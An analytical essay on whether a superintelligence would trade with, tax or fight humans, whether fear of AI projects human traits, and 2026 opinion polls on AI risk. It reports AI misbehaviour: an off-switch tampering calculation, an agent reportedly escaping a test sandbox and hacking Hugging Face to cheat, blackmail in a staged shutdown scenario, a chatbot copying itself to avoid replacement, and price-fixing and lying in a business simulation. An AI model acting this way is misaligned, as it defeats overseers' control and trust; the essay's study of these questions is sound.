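She estimates the price of having ants clean a floor. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants could live on 2 kilograms of sugar a day, which costs around $3. Going by how fast meat ants strip a carcass, a colony could carry off about 70 grams a day, more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. If the ants wanted $5, that would compare with around $35 an hour for a human cleaner, and sweeping a floor is one of the jobs at which ants have the least advantage over us.

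We can't get ants' work by force, because killing them would only leave us with their dirt and a few crumbs. Grace thinks we would trade with them if we could explain what we wanted. We can't, and ants may also forget an agreement they made five minutes ago. An AI could talk to us, so it wouldn't have this communication problem.

Her argument corrects a mistake. Trade creates value by matching what one side needs with what the other can do, and a thief can't simply take a service as he could take an object. Even someone with no useful skills can offer to get out of the way. If ants could understand the offer "leave the house and we won't poison you", both species would gain.

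But that agreement also shows how bad a deal can be. The ants get to live only if they have somewhere else to go that nobody else wants. They could earn more by cleaning, but only until someone could build a robot that did it for less than $5 a day. Grace concedes that AI systems will probably do everything humans do eventually, and that we would then be less useful to them than talking ants would be to us. She doubts that this will happen as soon as AI becomes very powerful, and expects people to have "a bunch of niche uses for a while".

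The stronger side can also extract a service by force if the weaker side has nowhere to go. Beekeepers can't explain anything to bees, but they take honey every year and leave the hive enough to survive. An economic model predicts something close to this for people under a superintelligence.

### Skimming, taxing and paying in advance

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, imagines a superintelligence that cares nothing for human welfare and wants zinc, which humans own. He first assumes that humans can punish theft, then weakens their position step by step.

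| What humans can do | A patient AI | An impatient AI |
|---|---|---|
| Punish the AI at a bearable cost | Trades | Trades |
| Move to a rival AI's territory | Takes some of the zinc | Takes everything, and people leave |
| Nothing, since one AI controls everything | Taxes them | Takes everything |
| Refuse to produce more than they need, when the AI can steal only once | Pays in advance | Ignores them |

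Taxation pays for the same reason that beekeepers leave some honey. Suppose the AI could take everything and get 100 units of zinc this year, but only 10 a year afterwards, because people would have no reason to produce more. Or it could take 40 every year. Thompson's condition for choosing the tax then becomes

value of next year's zinc relative to this year's ≥ (100 − 40)/(100 − 10) = 2/3

An AI that valued next year's zinc at more than two-thirds of this year's would therefore tax people instead of robbing them. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be very patient, since it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan.

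In the last case the AI has only one chance to steal, so it has no reason to protect future output. But it can't take zinc that nobody has mined yet. If people produce only enough for themselves, the AI has to pay them in advance to get more. Thompson calls this the bleakest scenario, although under his payoffs humans get their best possible result if the AI is patient enough to pay.

Thompson concludes that full-scale robbery requires humans to be unable to punish the AI or escape it, and the AI to be short-sighted. This usefully corrects the assumption that power and indifference are enough, but it gives little reason to expect a bargain. Whether people live under rival AIs or a single ruler, the AI in his model never trades, because it always gains more by taking part of people's zinc than by buying it. Thompson accepts that such a ruler could be a slave-owner who keeps people healthy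 so that they work better.

His argument also needs a fourth condition, that the AI can't replace the people. Suppose it takes everything in the first year and then gets 50 units a year from mining machines on the same land. It gets more every year than the tax would bring in, so no amount of patience protects the people. Patience would even make things worse, because an immortal AI would find it worthwhile to buy machines that cost ten years' worth of taxes, while a short-sighted one wouldn't.

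Thompson's answer is comparative advantage. In a footnote he suggests that the AI would rather spend its computing power on nanomachines or interstellar engineering and leave zinc mining to people, whose time is worth less. But a superintelligence would need to design a simple mining machine only once, and people would then be competing with the machine. If the AI is short of land or energy, employing people who use a lot of either would worsen the shortage, however little their time is worth.

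Rival AIs may not protect people for long either. Miners can move to another territory, but they have to leave the ore behind. The AIs might also have no reason to compete. In a passage of *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) headed "Anthropomorphic Capitalism", Yudkowsky argued against the idea that selfish AIs trading with each other would outcompete AIs with shared goals, as capitalist countries had outcompeted communist ones. He wrote that humans rely on trade because evolution made them selfish, so cooperation had to benefit each of them individually. AIs with a common goal could send resources wherever they were most useful, and could imitate a market whenever that worked better. He was writing about friendly AIs, but the same is true of unfriendly ones that share a goal, so humans couldn't easily play them off against each other.

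Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from humans and harms them only by accident, through pollution for example. He thinks humanity might bribe it to stop, but if the AI is self-sufficient, it's hard to see what humanity could offer it.

### A promise that will not hold

Two sides may be unable to rely on a deal even when both have something to gain from it. War between rational enemies is puzzling because it destroys things they could have divided. The political scientist James Fearon offered two main explanations in 1995. Each side knows things about its own strength that it has reason to lie about, and either side may be unable to make promises that the other can believe. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, which applies his theory to states racing to build superintelligence, considers the inability to make believable promises the more dangerous cause.

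Political scientists use the term "commitment problem" for a bargain that fails because one side will later be strong enough to profit from breaking it. Suppose humans and an AI dispute something worth 100, and a fight would do damage worth 10 to each side. The AI would probably lose a fight today but would almost certainly win one in a few years.

| | Now | Later |
|---|---|---|
| AI's chance of winning | 20% | 95% |
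| What humans can expect from fighting | 80 − 10 = 70 | 5 − 10 = −5 |
| What the AI can expect from fighting | 20 − 10 = 10 | 95 − 10 = 85 |
| Most that the AI would leave humans to avoid a fight | 90 | 15 |

Today, any division that gives humans between 70 and 90 is better for both sides than a fight. The AI might offer them 75 permanently if they let it grow. But once it is strong, it would get 25 by keeping that promise and 85 by fighting. Humans can foresee this, and they can expect 70 by fighting now and at most 15 by waiting, so they fight, although both sides would have preferred the deal.

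Giving humans more in advance doesn't solve this. Suppose the 100 is income per decade, and whoever wins a fight now keeps it for two decades. Fighting now is then worth 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150 to humans. If the AI let them have everything in the first decade, they could still count on only 100 from that decade and 15 from the next, or 115 in total.

Humans would hold back if fighting cost them more than 65, since they could then expect less than 15 from it. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021) restates the political scientist Robert Powell's general result that a side losing power attacks to prevent the loss unless war would cost it enough. The speed of the change also matters, because with the costs assumed in this example, humans have a reason to fight only if the AI's chance of winning is about to rise by more than 20 percentage points. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein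 applies this theory to AI of broadly human ability and proposes, among other measures, capping improvements in what AI can do. But a slow rise isn't necessarily safe, because humans who looked only one step ahead could accept every small change and still end up with 15.

Economic growth could make waiting more attractive to humans. If a strong AI increased the amount in dispute from 100 to more than 1,200, it would have to leave humans more than 70, which is better than they could do by fighting now. But most of that comes from their remaining 5% chance of winning. If the AI were certain to win, it would leave them at most 10, the amount it would lose by fighting, however rich it became.

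The same difficulty can arise between humans, so it doesn't depend on the AI having an alien mind. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes it between the United States and China. While neither knows who will build superintelligence first, both might agree to share its benefits, because a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources is worth more to them than a 20% chance of all of it. Once one of them had won, it would have no incentive to share. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could credibly promise not to trample its rivals after winning such a race. If those rivals were very confident that it would both win and want to trample them, a believable promise might take technical breakthroughs as well as a lot of policy work. Convincing them would be easier if they were unsure.

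A superintelligence that understood the table above perfectly would still gain by breaking its promise. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues that intelligence doesn't automatically bring good bargaining, and gives humanity's wars as evidence. A superintelligence would need some way to bind itself to its promises. People use contracts and courts for this, and *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) says commitment problems would cripple commerce without them. But no court could enforce a judgment against something stronger than every government, and *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) finds that peace treaties are vulnerable to opportunism when nobody can enforce them.

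A machine might be able to make its commitments credible in ways that people can't. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* mentions tools for inspecting an AI's workings, which could make its commitments verifiable, and training that gives an AI a new goal. These would be most useful between AIs that understand each other. Humans would have to trust an inspection they might not be able to follow, and the retrained AI would have to be unable to restore its old goal.

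Thompson suggests that a superintelligence might voluntarily limit its own power, as some rulers did so that their subjects would invest more. For instance, it could fix its taxes in advance. But it would benefit from this only as long as it needed what people produced.

### Deals with weaker AIs

Most proposals for deals concern AIs that humans could still defeat. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue for damages, as corporations can. They have in mind "moderately powerful" AIs that can plan and have goals people don't share. Today an AI company can switch off or reprogram such a system whenever it likes, and has good reason to, because a replacement that shared more of the company's goals would be worth more. An AI that expects this has little to lose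 by resisting.

They describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, with invented payoffs. If humans and AI leave each other alone, each gets 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Attacking therefore gives each side a higher payoff whatever the other side does.

One might try to solve this by giving AIs a right not to be deleted. Humans could still make an AI work for them, but would have to treat it well enough to leave it 1,500 of the 5,000. The AI would then rather obey than fight for 1,000, and humans would rather exploit it for 3,500 than leave it alone for 3,000. But this fails if a one-sided attack brings in only 3,999, because the AI has to get more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000, which adds up to more than 4,000. The AI would also doubt that humans would respect a right that costs them money, especially if they feared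 what it might become.

Salib and Goldstein prefer contracts because both sides gain from them. People might give an AI computing power to use for its own purposes, and the AI might give them a cure for a cancer. A single contract not to destroy each other would be worthless, because a side that had been destroyed could not sue. But thousands of small deals would give each side future gains that it would lose by attacking. Owning property also gives the AI something that a court can take away, which makes threats of punishment effective.

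They think this could last a long time. Even if AIs were better than people at every valuable task, their time might be so valuable that they would rather pay people to do the lesser ones. How much safety this buys depends on how much the AI gains from having people around. In the earlier example, a strong AI gets 85 by fighting. If peace also brings it gains from trade that a war would end, it can leave humans more than 15 and still prefer peace. In general,

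most that the AI would leave humans = 100 × (1 − p) + c + g

where p is its chance of winning, c is what a fight would cost it and g is what it gains by trading with them. To keep 70 against an AI with a 95% chance of winning, humans would have to offer it trade worth 55. If trade were worth only a thousandth of what people own, as it was in the hamburger example, they could keep 15.1. Armstrong made his figures up, but so did Salib and Goldstein, and nobody knows which are closer to the truth.

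Other proposals are smaller and could start now. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports on researchers who want to offer a scheming AI money or computing time in return for working honestly or revealing what it has done. An AI too weak to be sure of seizing power might accept. By the formula, an AI with a small chance of winning and a lot to lose should settle for little.

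Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish, who works on model welfare at Anthropic, tried something like this with Claude 3 Opus. They let it object to tasks it didn't want to do, and in some cases offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. It took the deal more than 75% of the time, and they paid. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than letting it take its objection to Fish. So the model responded to an offer, but the experiment gives no evidence that money can secure its cooperation.

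Transformer describes several other difficulties. Researchers often deceive AIs in safety tests, so an AI has little reason to believe an offer is real. Lukas Finnveden and two colleagues suggest that companies mark genuine offers as honest and compensate AIs they have deceived. It is also unclear whether a deal with one copy of a model would bind the others. Paying for evidence of past scheming might encourage an AI to scheme and keep evidence of it. Humans can check whether an AI has pointed out a flaw it hid in a safety test, but not whether it will keep a promise not to kill them.

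Alexa Pan, who studies deals with AIs at Redwood Research, thinks offering an AI payment doesn't have to mean treating it as a person, because the AI only has to act as if it could make deals. Researchers can test whether a payment changes what an AI does without assuming that it feels or wants anything as a human does. But a deal that worked on a weak AI wouldn't show what the AI would do once it could win a conflict with humans.

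### Forecasts and projections

A person who expects a superintelligence to bargain may be making a forecast about p, c or g. Superintelligence doesn't guarantee power. A new system that runs on a company's computers and needs people to maintain power stations and make chips might be much cleverer than anyone and still have a lot to lose by fighting. It would have good reason to bargain with humans, at least until robots could do that maintenance and manufacturing. Someone who expects that to take decades could be badly wrong without having confused the AI with a human.

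Other reasons for expecting a deal are mistaken whatever the AI is like. Comparative advantage doesn't prove that people will keep their land and energy, because the theorem assumes that they do. Rational parties do prefer a settlement to a destructive fight, but the settlement can leave the weaker side with almost nothing, and the parties may not reach one if power is shifting quickly.

People project human motives onto an AI when they expect it to deal fairly because fairness is normal, or to repay humanity for having made it. An AI might have such motives if its developers managed to instill them, or if it picked them up from human writing. In 2001 Yudkowsky imagined an AI that gave humanity 1% of the galaxy in return for being its parents and kept the rest. He called this "actually a decent payoff", since 1% of a galaxy is far more than people own today. But an AI that needed nothing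 from us would give us that share only if it cared about us, so anyone who expects the share needs a reason to think it would care.

It can be hard to tell why someone expects a superintelligence to bargain, but one could ask whether they would still expect a deal if machines did everything people do for a hundredth of the cost and humans had no chance of winning a fight. If they change their mind, they were relying on economics, but if they say the AI would surely still owe us something, they are thinking of it as a person.

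## Whether fear of AI also rests on human analogy

Someone who expects a superintelligence to repay humanity for creating it may be picturing a person. Several scientists say that people who expect it to seize power are also picturing a person, with a drive to dominate that humans got from evolution and a machine need not have. Yudkowsky argued much the same in 2001 against people who expected AIs to revolt, but he later came to fear AI for other reasons.

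### An instinct that machines never evolved

In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, the psychologist Pinker (2015) defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, whatever that goal is. He thinks stories of AI takeover "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence", and finds it telling that so few people imagine an AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no wish to rule. In Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots* (2018), he added that jet planes fly better than eagles, yet nobody worries that they will swoop down and seize our cattle. He also argued that a designed mind could just as easily resemble the shmoo, a comic-strip creature that barbecues itself for people to eat.

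In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American, Zador, a neuroscientist, and LeCun (2019) use elephants to argue that dominance goes with testosterone more than with intelligence. They point out that female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. Since AI never went through natural selection, Zador and LeCun expect its intelligence to serve whatever goals people set for it.

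Elephants show that a clever animal needn't want to rule. But male elephants fight over something scarce, and a machine might also have a reason to fight for something it needed, even without an instinct for fighting.

AI may also be subject to selection. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* reports that Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argues that competition between companies and between armies amounts to natural selection and will make AIs selfish. Whether selection makes AIs selfish depends on which ones survive. Dog breeders chose which animals would reproduce and got tamer dogs. But Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) notes that when people try to wipe out a pest, the animals best at escaping go on to breed. Similarly, if developers delete every model they catch misbehaving, they could end up keeping the ones that hide it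 best.

### Danger without a will to power

The usual reply to Pinker is that power would be useful even to a machine that didn't value it for its own sake. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued this in a 2012 paper. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and a machine can't reach many goals once someone has switched it off. Writers on AI call this instrumental convergence, because systems with very different goals would have reason to pursue the same means.

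Suppose an AI is working on a task, and there is a 20% chance that its operators will switch it off before it finishes. It could try to disable the off switch, but if the attempt fails they will certainly switch it off. Let s be the chance that they switch it off if it does nothing, q the chance that tampering works, and v the value it places on finishing. Tampering pays when

q × v > (1 − s) × v

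which here means when q is above 80%. The v cancels out, so it makes no difference whether the AI is curing a disease or making paper clips, or whether it cares about finishing a lot or only slightly. Even a shmoo that cared only about feeding people would have a reason to stop anyone from locking it out of the kitchen.

This calculation contains no anger, pride or fear of death. But it does assume an agent that chooses actions by their consequences and cares about nothing except its task. Suppose the AI also places a value c on leaving the switch alone. Tampering then pays only when

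q × v − c > (1 − s) × v

With a 95% chance of success, tampering would gain the AI 15% of the task's value. If it valued leaving the switch alone more than that, it wouldn't tamper.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objects that the word "goal" covers two different things. Evolved creatures have drives that stay the same in every situation and are tied to a sense of self, whereas a program has a narrow target that depends on its context. But a program can work out what it must protect to reach its target without having a sense of self. Deep Blue protected its king although, as *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism* points out, it had no passion for chess. Boudry is right, though, that a goal's scope matters. Deep Blue considered only the board, so it had no reason to stop anyone from unplugging it. People who fear AI need to show that future systems will plan across the wider world, and they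 can't show that just by calling a system's target a "goal".

Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* complain that Pinker has never dealt with instrumental convergence. The complaint is partly unfair, because in 2015 he considered an AI that commandeers energy for one goal at the expense of human safety. He replied that AI progresses slowly enough for engineers to build in safeguards. He also asked why a machine would want to disable those safeguards, and the off-switch example suggests a reason.

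In 2018 Pinker added that an AI clever enough to rewire human brains would also be clever enough to understand what people meant by an instruction. Yudkowsky and Soares agree, but fear that it wouldn't care. Pinker's own distinction between intelligence and goals supports them, because it implies that a machine can understand what people want without wanting it too. His stronger point is that engineers test a system before they give it control of anything important.

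An incident in July 2026 showed that testing itself can go wrong. According to WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, OpenAI said its AI had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find information that would help it cheat on the test. The AI's goal was as narrow as Boudry would want, and OpenAI's account mentions no desire for power. Some experts thought OpenAI was wrong to blame the technology, and people had chosen to run the test with reduced guardrails.

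### Characters learned from human writing

Language models may be less alien than the AI Yudkowsky had in mind in 2001, because they learn from human writing and developers train them to play a humanlike character.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe how human analogy could help people predict an AI's behaviour. In pre-training, a model learns to predict how a text continues. To continue a story about a man who wants the same job as his friend, it has to predict what such a man would do, so it learns to imitate many kinds of people and fictional characters. In post-training, developers reward helpful answers, which brings out and refines one character, called the Assistant. Users mostly deal with this character, so thinking about its personality can help them predict what it will do, even if the network that produces it is nothing like a person.

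The best evidence is that models sometimes learn much more from an example than it shows. When researchers trained models to put security flaws into users' code without being asked, the models went on to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. This didn't happen when the users in the training examples had asked for the flaws, although the code was the same. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who sabotages code unprompted is probably malicious, whereas someone who does it on request is only following instructions. Similarly, praising a child for playing a bully in a school play teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

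After similar training had made GPT-4o misbehave, other researchers found a pattern in its internal activity that was also active when it processed quotations from morally dubious characters. They could increase or reduce the misbehaviour by strengthening or weakening this pattern. The misbehaviour seems to have drawn on what GPT-4o had already learned about villains from human writing.

The fact that AI never evolved a drive for dominance is less reassuring because language models learn from the writing of humans, who did. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour in AI to come from familiar traits such as ambition, megalomania, paranoia and resentment. They think a model might sabotage its developer if the Assistant character it plays believes that people have mistreated it. Yudkowsky and Soares reject forecasts of vengeful AI that assume humanlike emotions "without further argument".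 Training on human writing provides such an argument for expecting vengeful behaviour, but not for expecting vengeful feelings.

Warnings about AI may also have taught models some of what people fear. When researchers once started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", the model continued with "making paperclips", a stock example in writing about AI risk. Marks and colleagues think it extremely unlikely that post-training had encouraged this goal. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) describes Geoffrey Hinton telling a London audience about a chatbot that copied itself to another server when researchers said they would replace it. It might have done so because it couldn't finish its task otherwise or because machines in stories do such things, but we can't tell which from the behaviour alone.

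Marks and colleagues don't know how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant explains. The network might be a neutral simulator without aims of its own, or something alien that plays the Assistant for its own purposes. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a message in which the user was flipping a coin to choose the model's next task. Heads meant a puzzle about dice, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the test, it tended to favour the side that led to the task it preferred, while the same model before post-training was usually close to 50–50. The Assistant's preferences had apparently affected what the model wrote in the user's message.

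Future AI may also become less humanlike. AlphaZero taught itself chess and Go, so it can't have learned to pursue a win by imitating people. Marks and colleagues think that much heavier post-training could make language models less humanlike too, though they didn't notice this in 2025, when such training increased a lot. They work for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and their evidence is mostly a survey of existing results, so their theory still needs independent tests.

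### Silent words inside a model

A model could behave like a person and still work very differently inside. In neuroscience, global workspace theory holds that most of the brain's work is unconscious, and that a thought becomes conscious when it enters a small shared channel that many other parts of the brain can use. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, tests for something similar in Claude. They calculated how a small change in the model's internal activity would affect its chance of producing each word later, averaged over 1,000 texts. They used this to list words that the model was ready to produce but hadn't, and they call the set of matching internal patterns the J-space.

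Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers changed these patterns. When they asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" appeared in the J-space and Claude answered 8. When they replaced "spider" with "ant", it answered 6. In another test, they replaced "Spanish" with "French" while Claude read a Spanish passage. Claude then called the language French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. When they deleted the J-space, Claude could chat as before but could do almost no multi-step reasoning.

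People can also speak grammatically without thinking about grammar, while a puzzle takes conscious effort. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who helped develop the theory that inspired the discovery, call it a landmark for the study of consciousness. But they also stress how Claude differs from the brain. Activity in the brain keeps circulating in loops, while Claude works in a single direction each time it produces a piece of text. Claude also has no body and no lasting memory of its own experiences.

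These experiments show how Claude uses information, but not what its goals are. They may also make it look more human than it is. In its basic form, the method finds only concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary, so it would miss an idea that people have no word for. The J-space also accounts for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity.

One of the experiments does concern behaviour that people fear. In a staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read e-mails revealing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. It never threatened blackmail, but its J-space contained "fake" and "fictional". Suppressing such patterns sometimes led it to threaten blackmail, so its good behaviour may have depended partly on suspecting a test.

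### Right answers by other routes

*On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) warns against assuming that a model thinks like a person because it answers like one, since two systems can give the same answers by different methods. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) tested a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on arithmetic with numbers in different bases, where researchers can write down the steps they would expect. The network solved almost all the problems it hadn't seen in training, and its internal activity contained the intermediate quantities of a textbook solution. But when the researchers traced one route by which information reached the answer, that route didn't carry those quantities. Someone who had looked only for the quantities might have concluded that the network was using them. The study covers only one artificial task, and the network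 may use the quantities on some other route.

Dehaene and Naccache mention earlier work in which a language model's account of how it had added numbers had little to do with how it had added them. This may be a similarity between language models and people, since people also make up explanations for what they do. In experiments on "choice blindness", people give reasons for choices they didn't make.

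An unfamiliar method can also fail in unfamiliar ways. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 internally worked out that the equation was correct, answered that it was wrong, then apologised and said it was correct. Marks and colleagues compare this to an actor who has received contradictory stage directions. If an AI's good conduct can break down in the same way, knowing that it plays a decent character is only limited reassurance.

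### AI as a tool

Some people object to picturing AI as a creature of any kind, human or alien. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticise both utopians and doomsayers for treating AI as "a separate species". When they call AI normal, they are describing today's systems, predicting the foreseeable future and recommending how people should treat the technology. They don't mean that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

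In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, a 2026 interview in Persuasion, Narayanan says that AI's effects, good and bad, will take decades to arrive because so much has to happen between a model gaining an ability and the economy making use of it. The history of electricity supports this view, but it shows how quickly people adopted a tool that never tried to get around its own safety controls. An AI that breaks into another company's servers can do harm before the economy has reorganised to use it.

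Narayanan has since said, in a July talk titled *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), that the theory holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as AI beginning to improve itself. He takes that possibility seriously but doubts that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* lists an August 2026 essay on two case studies in which AI agents couldn't yet do open-ended AI research. So the normal-technology view is mainly about the period before a superintelligence, and gives little reason to expect one to behave like a tool.

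*Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* complains that the word "normal" hides how capable Narayanan expects AI to become. Its writer understood him to mean systems that could make most or all of a chief executive's big decisions. People could still call such a system a tool, but they would depend on it much more than on a tool they direct themselves.

### A superintelligence that doubts itself

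Even if a superintelligence would be an agent, its designers might be able to choose what kind of agent it is. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Humble Superintelligence*, agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that there is a significant chance a superintelligence would wipe out humanity. He thinks people could reduce that chance by making the AI humble, cautious and multilateral. His model of humility is a philosophy professor who could easily out-argue a student about Kant but accepts that the student may be right. A cautious AI would take small steps and wait for others' reactions. A multilateral one would seek the approval of humans and other AIs before acting, without manipulating them.

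These last two traits address a danger in acting on one's own judgement. If anyone can make a change alone, one person who favours it can impose it on 99 who don't. An AI that needed the others' approval couldn't do this, however sure it was.

Humility alone would protect people much less. If an AI had disagreed with humans 10,000 times and been wrong once, its best estimate of the chance that the humans were right next time would be about one in 10,000. Schwitzgebel suggests that an AI could stay humble by imagining another superintelligence that disagreed with it, but it might still ignore human opinions while respecting those of its equals.

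Schwitzgebel also imagines a superintelligence inspired by Daoism, which would value humans as a nature lover values wild animals and leave them alone. A reader, Jared Harris, replied that the AI might end up preserving nature against people's wishes or manipulating them invisibly, and Schwitzgebel was inclined to agree. According to a later comment, such an attitude would let the AI "manage" us almost without limit.

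Schwitzgebel says that a superintelligence could "probably" be humble by design, but doesn't explain how engineers would achieve this. As one possible method, Marks and colleagues suggest adding stories to the training data about AIs that are comfortable with people switching them off, since fiction contains few such characters. In a 2026 study they cite, models trained on more descriptions of well-behaved AIs before post-training behaved better after it, and models trained on more descriptions of malign AIs behaved worse. This makes a humble chatbot plausible, but nobody knows whether the character would survive the training that makes a system superintelligent.

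### When to trust a human comparison

People can reasonably expect an AI to resemble humans in ways it could have learned from human writing. A chatbot may sound hurt when someone insults it, and training it to cheat at one task may make it behave like a cheat elsewhere. But we shouldn't expect the same of a system that learned entirely by playing against itself.

Observed behaviour can also justify a comparison, even when its cause is unclear. In a simulation, researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to run a business for maximum profit, and it fixed prices with competitors and lied in negotiations. That is a good reason to expect similar conduct from a similar model with the same instructions. But the blackmail experiment shows that a small change can be enough to alter the result.

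A comparison is much less reliable when it rests only on habit. People who assume a cleverer machine will be more ambitious, because clever rivals often are, have no more evidence than those who assume it will be grateful to its makers. The argument from goals and means doesn't rest on this habit, but its conclusion depends on how far an AI's goals reach and what else the AI values. Researchers can partly test both in today's models, but not yet in a superintelligence.

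## What the public and experts believe about the danger

By the autumn of 2026, most Americans were telling pollsters that they were worried about the danger. Yet those who say that people picture a superintelligence as human are usually trying to explain why people aren't worried enough.

The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported the results of an AP-NORC poll on 8 October. In the poll, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right, and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

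Americans seem to worry about AI more than people in most other countries. The Pew Research Center surveyed over 42,000 people in 37 countries between February and May, according to *Nálunk is nőtt az AI miatt aggódók aránya* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site 444. In the median country, 37% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. In Pew's American survey that June, the figure was 52%.

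Polls about human extinction give very different results depending on the question. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) presents a poll by the magazine The Argument. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports one that the research firm Public First ran for Politico. The table compares both with Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

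| Pollster and date (2026) | Who answered | What they said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument, 29 May–3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Public First, 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% |
| | | AI poses a significant risk of destroying humanity | 20% |
| | | AI poses a moderate risk of destroying humanity | 26% |
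| Quinnipiac, published 30 September | Adults | Very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% |
| | | Somewhat concerned about this | 35% |

The answers to Quinnipiac's question are the hardest to interpret because they mix how likely people think extinction is with how bad they think it would be. Of two people who think extinction very unlikely, one might be "very concerned" because it would be so terrible, and the other "not concerned" because it is so unlikely.

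Questions about risk leave room for interpretation too. The majority in the Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) includes people who saw a moderate risk. Without them, the share falls from 63% to 37%. In an earlier YouGov poll, 44% thought AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 70% thought the same of nuclear weapons and 62% of an act of God. Many people probably call a disaster "somewhat likely" when they mean only that it could happen.

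Few Americans dismiss the danger outright. In a Quinnipiac poll, only 25% said they were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

### Worried about other things first

In The Argument's poll, most voters who thought AI likely to cause extinction didn't rank it among their top issues. 27% of voters thought extinction likely, and a quarter of all voters thought so but didn't name AI as one of their two top issues. Only 6% of voters did name it. Most of those, about 4% of all voters, didn't expect extinction and presumably had other reasons, such as jobs.

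Jain's title says these voters "don't care", which goes too far. Voters could name only two issues, and someone who can't pay the rent may name the cost of living without being indifferent to human extinction. The question also gave no time frame, so some may have been thinking of the distant future. Others may feel that they can't do anything about the danger. Ron Theusch, a truck driver interviewed for coverage of the AP-NORC poll, mentioned the film *Terminator* and then said he couldn't control what happened. His main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job.

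Many people support restrictions on AI when pollsters propose them. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. In the Public First poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted it to continue. Agreeing with a pollster takes no effort, but some British people say they have also changed their behaviour. In an Opinium poll described in LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*, almost one in four said they had stopped using AI or used it less because of the warnings, though most of these had only cut down.

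When Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans also worry about AI models harming people on their own. But someone who fears criminals using chatbots may never have thought about what goals a superintelligence would have, so we can't assume that everyone who is worried about AI has an accurate picture of superintelligence.

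### Did the attack on Hugging Face change minds?

If people underrate the danger of AI because they have never seen it act against anyone's wishes, the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 should have made them more worried.

Quinnipiac asked one question both before and after the attack: whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In March 2026, 55% expected more harm, up 11 points from the previous April, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September the figure was 53%. The increase therefore came before the attack, and the two-point fall could easily be chance. But the question is a poor measure of how much people fear rogue agents, because someone could be terrified of them and still find AI useful for planning meals.

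In June, 27% of voters thought extinction likely, and in September, 37% of adults saw at least a significant risk. The difference doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, because the pollsters asked different questions of different groups. Public First began the later survey just as several current and former Anthropic employees were warning that AI could kill everyone and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for a slowdown. Even if concern did rise, these warnings might have caused the increase rather than the attack.

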